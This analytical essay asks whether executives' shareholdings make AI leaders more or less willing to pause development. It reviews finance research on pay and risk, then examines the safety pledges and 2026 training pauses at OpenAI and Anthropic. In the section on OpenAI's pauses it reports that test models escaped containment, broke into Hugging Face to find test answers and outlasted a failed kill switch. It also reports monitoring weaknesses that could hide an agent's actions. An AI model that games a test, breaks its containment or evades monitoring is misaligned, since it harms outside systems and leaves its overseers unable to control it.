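Options reward executives when the share price rises but cost them little when it falls. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. The chief executive can play it safe, which keeps the price at $100, or rush out a product that is equally likely to send the price to $140 or $50. The average price after a rushed launch is $95, so shareholders would prefer the safe choice.

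| What the chief executive holds | Value if he plays safe | Average value if he rushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million shares | $100 million | $95 million |
| 1 million options to buy at $100 | $0 | $20 million |
| 1 million options to buy at $20 | $80 million | $75 million |

Only the executive with options to buy at $100 gains from rushing. Companies normally grant options at the current share price, so new options resemble those in the second row. After the price has risen a long way, they resemble those in the third row and work much like shares. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* described a study that found that chief executives were likely to take large risks when they were starting to build up options, but could become very cautious once the options had gained value.

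Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, separated the effects of options from those of ordinary share ownership. They used two standard measures:

delta = how much an executive's wealth changes when the share price changes

vega = how much it changes when the share price becomes more volatile

Shares have a high delta and almost no vega, while options can be high in both. The study covered 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, with 17,831 yearly observations. It compared each company with itself in other years, using official records of penalties for breaking health and safety or employment law.

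A one-standard-deviation increase in vega was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% larger penalties. Delta had no significant effect on the number of violations. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so a 6.7% increase amounts to roughly one extra violation every 37 years, which is a small effect for one company but adds up across an economy.

Chircop and colleagues also tested whether options cause violations, using a 2005 American accounting rule that made companies count options as an expense. Many companies then cut back on options. Violations fell more among the third of companies that had relied most on options than among the third that had relied least. Because the rule had nothing to do with workplace safety, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the recall study.

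The comparison still has a weakness because the light users started with more than four times as many violations, on average, as the heavy users. Other events in those years may therefore have affected the two groups differently. Studies that used the same rule to test for other kinds of risk-taking have had mixed results. One found little sign that companies made safer investments after cutting options.

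The researchers traced the extra violations to cuts in safety-related spending and to heavier workloads. They also found the link was weaker when directors had fewer other commitments and could watch management more closely. An AI company could cut corners in similar ways, by shortening the tests before a release or having too few people run them.

Share awards can also have a one-sided payoff if the executive receives the shares only when the share price reaches a target. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Do CEO Mega Grants Pay Out for Companies and Shareholders?* (2026) examined very large awards to chief executives and found that 63% had performance targets, most of them extremely ambitious. Airbnb's 2020 award offered its chief executive 12 million shares in ten equal instalments. The first instalment required a share price of $125 and the last required $485.

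An award tied to share-price targets creates a much stronger incentive when the price is near a target. With Airbnb's shares at $120, a rise of another $5 would have brought the chief executive 1.2 million shares worth $150 million. Announcing a pause at that point could have kept him from getting any of them, even if it barely moved the price. If OpenAI ever gives Altman equity, an award like this could discourage a pause more than ordinary shares of the same value would. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant already has a similar target.

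### Bank chief executives before the 2008 crisis

The 2008 financial crisis is the best test of whether owning a lot of stock makes leaders careful about a rare disaster. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 large American banks and other lenders. It calculated how much each chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price at the end of 2006, then compared this with shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

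Banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if large stakes made executives careful. A chief executive with nearly five times as much money tied to the share price as another tended to run a bank whose stock return was 9.6 percentage points lower and whose return on equity, a measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for each bank's size and earlier performance, and also when they left out the investment banks.

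Options and cash bonuses did not predict worse results, which seems to conflict with the research on recalls and workplace violations. One reason may be that most of the bank chiefs' options had already gained value. At the end of 2006, the share price was below the exercise price for only 12% of the options, so most worked much like shares.

The bank chiefs' stakes averaged $87.5 million. The two largest belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns ($1.06 billion) and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers ($911.5 million), whose banks both collapsed in 2008. On average, the chief executives lost $31.5 million on their shares, about half of their value. More than three quarters reported no sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported trades that would have protected the executives against a fall. They concluded that the executives had taken risks they thought were good for shareholders and had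 not seen the crash coming.

The finding has limits. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned, as opposed to the dollar value of the stake, had no significant link to shareholders' returns. The 95 banks also went through the same crisis at the same time, so their results are closer to one observation than to 95 independent ones. And the study measured shareholders' losses, not the much larger losses the crisis caused everyone else.

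Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann wrote in *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped* that executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which both failed in the crisis, were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership. Their full study, *The Wages of Failure*, added up bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008 and found that the top five executives had taken out about $1.4 billion in total at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman.

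Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the theory behind this objection the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

Both sides' figures can be right. An executive who collects $300 million over several years and then loses $900 million on his remaining shares has suffered a huge loss but is still very rich. The two sides disagree about what the executives were thinking beforehand. Fahlenbrach and Stulz can point out that anyone who expected a crash would have sold much more. Bebchuk and colleagues don't need to assume that the executives expected one, because someone who knows he will be rich whatever happens may worry less about unlikely disasters. Neither set of figures can settle this, and a study of two failed banks can't show whether executives at banks that survived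 had cashed out just as much.

Anthropic's founders now resemble these bankers in one way, because the money they made selling shares at the listing would keep them rich even if an accident made their remaining shares worthless. But they kept nearly all their shares, so they still have plenty of reason to avoid ruining the company.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also mention that chief executives may feel forced to pursue short-term growth if investors reward it, because they fear losing their jobs. A bank chief who stopped buying risky mortgages in 2006 would have reported lower profits than his competitors for a year or more before events proved him right. Altman could face similar pressure during a pause, and having no shares wouldn't protect him from it.

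### Executives who take a one-dollar salary

Some chief executives have taken a salary of one dollar a year, including Steve Jobs at Apple. When John Mackey of Whole Foods cut his salary to a dollar in 2006, he said he had enough money and that "the deeper motivations are for me to do service". Altman has given similar reasons for holding no shares.

*Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2011) identified 50 genuine cases of chief executives taking a one-dollar salary between 1992 and 2005. Most had given up their bonuses too, but 78% received shares or options, and their total pay was similar to that of chief executives at other companies. According to The Hustle's *Why some of America's top CEOs take a $1 salary*, the average executive in the study gave up about $610,000 in salary and gained about $2 million in equity.

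The final version of the research, *One dollar CEOs* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2019), found that after the salary cut, total pay was higher than at similar companies and returns to shareholders were lower. The earlier version had found similar total pay, which suggests that the result on pay depends on the details of the comparison, but neither version found that the CEOs made a real sacrifice on average.

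The 2011 paper also found that chief executives who accepted a one-dollar salary were richer and more overconfident than others. They tended to own large stakes in their companies, which had fewer big institutional shareholders to keep them in check. The researchers concluded that the tiny salary distracted the public from other benefits, including the freedom to pursue personal projects at shareholders' expense, but their evidence for this motive is indirect. It is easier to believe that rich people give up salaries more readily because they hardly notice the loss.

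Danielova and Liao found contrary evidence in *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*. Share prices rose when companies announced one-dollar salaries in a way that indicated they were tying the executive's interests to shareholders'. Investors may have been right to welcome those cases, or too hopeful at first. Poor returns could also reflect trouble that predated the salary cut, since companies in difficulty sometimes ask their leaders to accept less pay. But in the 2019 paper, returns were worst at companies that were not restructuring, which makes this explanation less likely. All of this research uses small samples, and even the larger set that Hamm, Jung and Wang (2015) collected for *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries* has only 93 chief executives.

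Forgoing shares is almost the opposite of taking a one-dollar salary. The executives in these studies gave up cash and usually received equity, so their pay depended more on the share price and they had more reason than before to dislike anything that would lower it. Altman takes a small salary and no shares, so his pay gives him no such reason.

The studies do suggest checking whether a leader who made a visible sacrifice received something else in its place. OpenAI's tax filings show no hidden pay to Altman through 2024, and the company has not given him equity. He could still gain through deals such as the Helion investment he reportedly proposed, which would not have appeared as pay in OpenAI's accounts. But OpenAI turned that deal down, and he had owned his Helion stake for years, so it would be wrong to call Helion a replacement for OpenAI shares.

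The same check applies to the Anthropic founders' giving pledge, which would let them keep control of the company and perhaps some say over how charities spend the money. They would still give up a great deal if they followed through, but unlike the one-dollar executives, they have so far only promised most of the sacrifice.

### Nonprofit nursing homes and companies owned by foundations

Hansmann's theory implies that nonprofits should provide better care than for-profit companies where customers can't easily judge its quality. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in nursing homes. Comondore, Devereaux, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies published between 1965 and 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in three. The other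 39 had less consistent results.

When the reviewers pooled the data, nonprofit homes were about 11% ahead on the amount or quality of staffing. Their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores, which good nursing can often prevent. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and did better on official inspections, but those differences could have been due to chance.

The differences are moderate, and ownership may not explain all of them. Residents were not randomly assigned to homes, so nonprofit homes may have had healthier or wealthier residents. The studies are also old. Still, the staffing result fits the idea that owners who can keep the savings spend less on care.

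The review offers much stronger support for removing the profit motive from a whole organisation than from one chief executive, as at OpenAI.

Companies owned by charitable foundations are a closer match for OpenAI. Denmark has many of them, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies.

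Low debt would make a pause easier to afford, and an owner that plans to keep a company for generations can accept a bad year. But the study measured financial patience, and a company can be patient about money and still harm the public. The low manager turnover could even be a drawback if a foundation had to dismiss a chief executive who refused to pause.

OpenAI also has less patient funding than the typical company in the Danish study. It depends on raising large sums from outside investors, and the Foundation has controlled the business in its present form only since October 2025. The Danish evidence applies even less to Anthropic, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

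### Applying the evidence to a pause

The research applies best to everyday safety work, such as how long a company tests a model or how many people it assigns to look for faults. AI companies make these decisions constantly, as manufacturers do, and an executive can save money by doing a little less each time. The research applies less well to a pause, which is a single, very expensive decision that the whole industry would notice.

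The amounts at stake are also far larger. When a bank's share price rose by 1%, its chief executive gained an average of $1.1 million. At Anthropic's offer price, Amodei gains about $197 million from a 1% rise, roughly 180 times as much. No study covers executives with stakes close to that size, and it isn't clear whether a larger stake would make him more or less careful. He has more money to protect, but each extra million matters less to someone who already has billions.

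Pauses are too rare to study in the same way. If leaders with shares paused in 30% of the cases where safety required it, and leaders without shares in 50%, researchers would need to observe about 90 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The leading AI companies may never face that many. The bank study is the only one here about a rare disaster, and it suggests that having a lot to lose doesn't help leaders who fail to see the danger.

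AI leaders can't claim to be as unaware of the danger as the bankers apparently were. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could be catastrophic, and Altman has said that OpenAI must be willing to stop. Even so, the head of an AI company could miss the danger in a particular model, much as a bank chief in 2006 knew that banks could fail but missed the danger in the mortgages his own bank held.

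Leaders also choose their own pay to some extent, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If Altman proved more willing to pause than Amodei, the reason might be his lack of shares, or he might already have been a more cautious person. If he was already more cautious, a company would not get the same caution by making its next chief executive give up equity. The 2005 accounting rule was useful to researchers because it changed executives' pay for reasons unrelated to their characters, but nothing comparable has happened to the heads of AI companies.

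## How have OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders acted on their safety promises?

The two companies' own records are more direct evidence about pauses than evidence from banks or nursing homes. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its training without waiting for its rivals, each time for a matter of weeks. Anthropic had made the clearer written promise to pause, but withdrew it in February 2026. There is no public record of either company stopping its most advanced work for long while competitors continued theirs.

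### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI had little to lose by making the promise in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. Keeping it now could mean giving up much of the future business that its $852 billion valuation is based on.

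OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met, although its leaders no longer describe AGI as distant. At the launch of Astra, Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Fortune. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the other project, but OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic relied on frightening people. OpenAI can also say it is ahead, in which case the clause doesn't apply. Outsiders could hardly ever prove OpenAI had broken this promise, so it has little value as a commitment.

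### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

That wording made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and its supply later grew tenfold, the team would have been due 20 units, or 2% of the larger supply. Keeping the promise would still have left OpenAI with fewer chips for training and running products, but that would have been a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

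Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups.

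The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, but it has never published figures that would let anyone check its progress. This is the closest either company has come to plainly breaking a measurable safety promise, and Altman had no shares in OpenAI at the time.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing a model. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

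The 2025 version also added an exception allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this exception is that withholding a model that helps with cyberattacks protects fewer people once anyone can download a similar one. But if every developer had such an exception and promised only to stay a little safer than the least careful company, one reckless release could lower safeguards across the industry.

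There is no public record of OpenAI using the exception. In a September 2026 interview, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, and he made no exception for rivals. However, OpenAI's staff work from the written policy, not from his interview remarks.

### Altman's change of view on licensing

In May 2023 Altman suggested the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. According to *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023), he also said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A testing rule would therefore have required roughly what OpenAI said it was already doing.

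Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether a federal standards agency should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it," though he added that it could help. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, described a marked shift since 2023. Altman did say he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", but regulation that met that condition could not require a company to pause.

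Altman could have sincerely changed his mind. By 2025 he was more worried about losing to China, and he may have seen badly designed rules elsewhere. But AI models had become much more capable, which made licensing more necessary by his own 2023 reasoning. His position also matched the politics at the time of each hearing. Senators from both parties wanted rules in 2023, while in 2025 the White House and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted fewer of them.

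By September 2026, as public alarm about AI grew, Altman was asking for common standards on how companies develop, test and monitor their models. He had no direct stake in OpenAI at any of these points, so a change in his shareholding can't explain why his view changed.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped from the test environment onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Altman called the episode OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy, according to Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*

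| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| Early September | Launched Astra |
| After 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models because another model had reached the internet |
| 1 October | Resumed training |

OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. At that level, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI therefore followed its written policy while the evidence was still uncertain, which counts in its favour. It launched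 Astra about four weeks later.

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards for success. OpenAI stopped this for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release but continued smaller training exercises and evaluations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, the Astra results and rapid progress in the company's own research. OpenAI did not answer when asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

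Altman wrote on X that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)). He soon had to do so again after a second escape, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dated to 20 September. TechSpot also reported that a kill switch had failed.

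The second pause lasted at most 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October asking him to keep the pause in place therefore probably did so after it had ended.

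These pauses show that OpenAI will stop some work without waiting for competitors, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss. To estimate roughly how the cost of a pause grows with its length, suppose that investors want a 15% annual return, so that $115 a year from now is worth $100 today. Suppose also that a pause delays all of OpenAI's future profits by its full length but doesn't lose the company any customers to rivals.

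| Length of pause | Fall in OpenAI's value | Loss at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5% | $4.6 billion |
| Six months | 6.7% | $58 billion |
| One year | 13% | $111 billion |

OpenAI's actual pauses probably cost less than the figure in the table's first row because they covered only part of its work and the company kept selling its existing models. A long pause would probably cost more than the table shows, since rivals could take customers permanently.

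A leader who cared only about profit might also have paused in these cases, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, strict new laws and the loss of business customers. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A harder test would be a model that was safe enough to sell for now but that OpenAI's researchers thought too dangerous to build on.

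Outsiders also can't fully confirm what the pauses achieved. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

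### The postponed OpenAI listing

On 11 September 2026, between the two pauses, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment". He added that the company felt no pressure to list. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

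The delay to OpenAI's listing predated the safety explanation for it. In June, reports had already put the listing in 2027 and said that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Before that, Friar, the chief financial officer, had told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counted three explanations for the same date (valuation, readiness and safety) but added that this did not make the safety explanation untrue.

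A wish for a higher share price is a more plausible hidden reason for the delay than weak sales, at least for September. Friar had just said that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 20% between June and July, and reports of a missed revenue target came only in December. OpenAI could also expect less competition for investors' money if it didn't sell shares at about the same time as Anthropic. A delay also postpones when OpenAI must publish details of its dealings with companies Altman partly owns, though there is no evidence that this influenced him.

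Postponing the listing delayed OpenAI's access to public investors and could delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion. But it doesn't slow the development of any model. It can make a later pause easier, because a private company has no public share price that could fall in response. By itself, the postponement shows little about whether OpenAI would pause development.

In his Vanity Fair interview the same day, Altman was asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets after a listing and its shares fell. He answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." Dina reported that he also promised to remind investors that the mission comes first, and said OpenAI was ready to increase revenue more slowly than it could. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) reported that Altman told Fortune he would have no problem standing up to investors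 if he had to pause or stop development altogether.

Altman would lose almost nothing directly if the share price fell, so he can say this more easily than a founder with a large stake. His statement is therefore weak evidence of his character, though he may be right that he would mind a fall less. A plain warning in OpenAI's prospectus would be more useful than either interview, because investors who had read it would find it harder to complain about a pause later.

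### Anthropic's pledge and its replacement

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were and set the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous before it had the matching safeguards ready. This was a real commitment to pause, with conditions outsiders could partly check. The policy let Anthropic loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building more powerful AI.

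The promise became far more expensive to keep as Anthropic grew. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in 2023. By the same rough method as above, a one-year delay would have cost its shareholders about $500 million then, and about $180 billion at the 2026 offer price.

Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy. In May 2025, it could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would meaningfully help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied stricter security and filters and released the model. The policy changed Anthropic's behavior, and it was meant to encourage spending on safeguards to avoid a pause. But the release didn't test whether Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

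In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it promises regular reports on risk. It drops the promise to pause regardless of ordinary competition. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

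Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. This is the familiar argument that stopping would let less careful rivals take the lead, and it could be correct.

However, Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have written a broader exception into the original policy. In the following years, rivals became stronger and Washington became less likely to regulate them. The founders' shares also became far more valuable, which gave them a larger financial reason to drop the promise. There is no direct evidence that they dropped it for this reason, or that a particular model was about to force a pause.

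Anthropic openly announced the change to its pause pledge, which is better than leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to honour. But a company that can withdraw such a pledge whenever it becomes too expensive hasn't made a commitment in Schelling's sense.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Estrada reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models act as people intend, then put the chance of human extinction above one in ten. Amodei called for a slowdown that month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

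Altman had already hinted at an agreement among AI companies, saying that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He also told Shontell that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

Shontell reported that Amodei puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% to 25%. By Altman's standard, someone who believes that should stop. Amodei could answer that his estimate covers everything the world's AI developers might do, and that stopping Anthropic alone would hardly reduce the risk. But every other developer could say the same, which is why he wants the government to set rules for all of them.

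Amodei described those rules in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

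The waiting period would cost Anthropic money even though its competitors would have to wait too. If it delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by its full length, the company's value would fall by 2% to 3%, and Amodei's own shares would lose about $450 million to $670 million at the offer price. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. Amodei is therefore asking for something that could hurt him financially, though much less than if Anthropic paused alone.

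David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written to suit itself. Large developers can afford evaluators and legal advice more easily than small ones. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was open to the same suspicion, but he stopped arguing for it when the politics changed. Amodei has been more consistent. In June 2025, when the White House was hostile to regulation, he wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. His record isn't perfect, though, because in 2024 Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 before concluding that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

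### Anthropic's listing and its critics

Anthropic didn't visibly slow down after Amodei's call. On 9 November it released two versions of its most capable model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, though it restricted Mythos to approved organisations because of that version's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Nine days later it priced its shares for the stock market.

That day, critics published a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn pause pledge. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The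 organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The critics are right that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't, and that it kept building more powerful models. Their conclusion that Anthropic is unsafe is a judgement, and the number of signatures doesn't prove it. Some signers want AI development to go faster and probably objected to Anthropic's warnings rather than its race to build stronger models. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI.

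The listing makes a pause harder in some ways. Anthropic now has many more shareholders, a share price that changes daily, and staff whose savings can fall with it. But the money it raised could also pay the company's bills during a pause. Amodei's supporters can argue that a developer needs this money to stay at the frontier until the government acts. That argument holds only if Anthropic would use its position to slow the race when it could, and so far it has used that position mainly to call for rules.

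Altman and Amodei faced the same public alarm that autumn. Altman said it was a bad time for a stock market listing, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, went ahead with one. Altman deserves less credit than this contrast suggests, because OpenAI had been expected to wait until 2027 anyway.

### Testimony about Altman's honesty

A pledge to pause also depends on the leader telling the truth about the risks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can't halt a dangerous release if the chief executive misleads it, whether or not he owns equity in the company.

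Murati testified about this under oath in a recorded deposition for the Musk trial in May 2026. Asked whether she had found Altman candid with her by autumn 2023, she answered, "Not always." She said that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and set executives against one another. *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also said Altman had not told her the truth when he claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review.

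Sutskever had made similar accusations. In a 2025 deposition for the same lawsuit, he confirmed writing to OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said much of his material came from Murati, so their accounts are not fully independent.

Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and Taylor's testimony supported him. In 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review of Altman's November 2023 dismissal, but it has not published the full review. The firm found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

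The claim about the safety review is the most serious for a pause pledge because it is specific and concerns a safeguard. But it is one colleague's account of a conversation, and Altman might have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati had little obvious reason to help Musk, though she now runs a company that competes with OpenAI. The testimony as a whole gives outsiders good reason to want independent confirmation of what Altman says about safety.

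No comparable testimony exists about Amodei, but Anthropic's leaders haven't faced a similar trial. Critics mostly accuse him of inconsistency, which is visible in public statements, rather than of deceiving colleagues in private.

### Comparing the two records

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's direct stake | None | About $20 billion at the offer price |
| Written pledge | Safeguards at set thresholds, with an exception for rivals' releases | A promise to delay that depends on being ahead |
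| Training halts in 2026 | Two, both after models escaped onto the internet | No public record of one |
| Chief executive's view of binding rules | For in 2023, against in 2025, for common standards in 2026 | Mostly for |

Both leaders say that slowing down properly requires others to do the same. Altman has at least said that OpenAI would act alone until others do, and it has briefly done so. Anthropic has said more openly that it probably wouldn't act alone.

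OpenAI had more reason to pause than Anthropic or Meta did, so its pause is not clear evidence that Altman's lack of shares made the difference. Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models that summer, but those models already had internet access, ABC News reported. Only OpenAI's had broken out of a closed test. Anthropic might have paused after a similar escape. The companies also differ in their boards, investors and products, and most of the people around Altman own a great deal of OpenAI stock.

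Each company's history also gives reason to doubt that shareholdings explain its leaders' conduct. Altman had no direct stake when OpenAI failed to give its safety team the promised computing power, when he turned against licensing, or when he paused training in 2026. His conduct changed while his shareholding stayed the same, so other things must have influenced it. Anthropic's founders held shares both when they promised to pause and when they withdrew the promise. Between those two decisions, their stakes became far more valuable, but Anthropic's rivals also grew stronger and the government became less willing to regulate.
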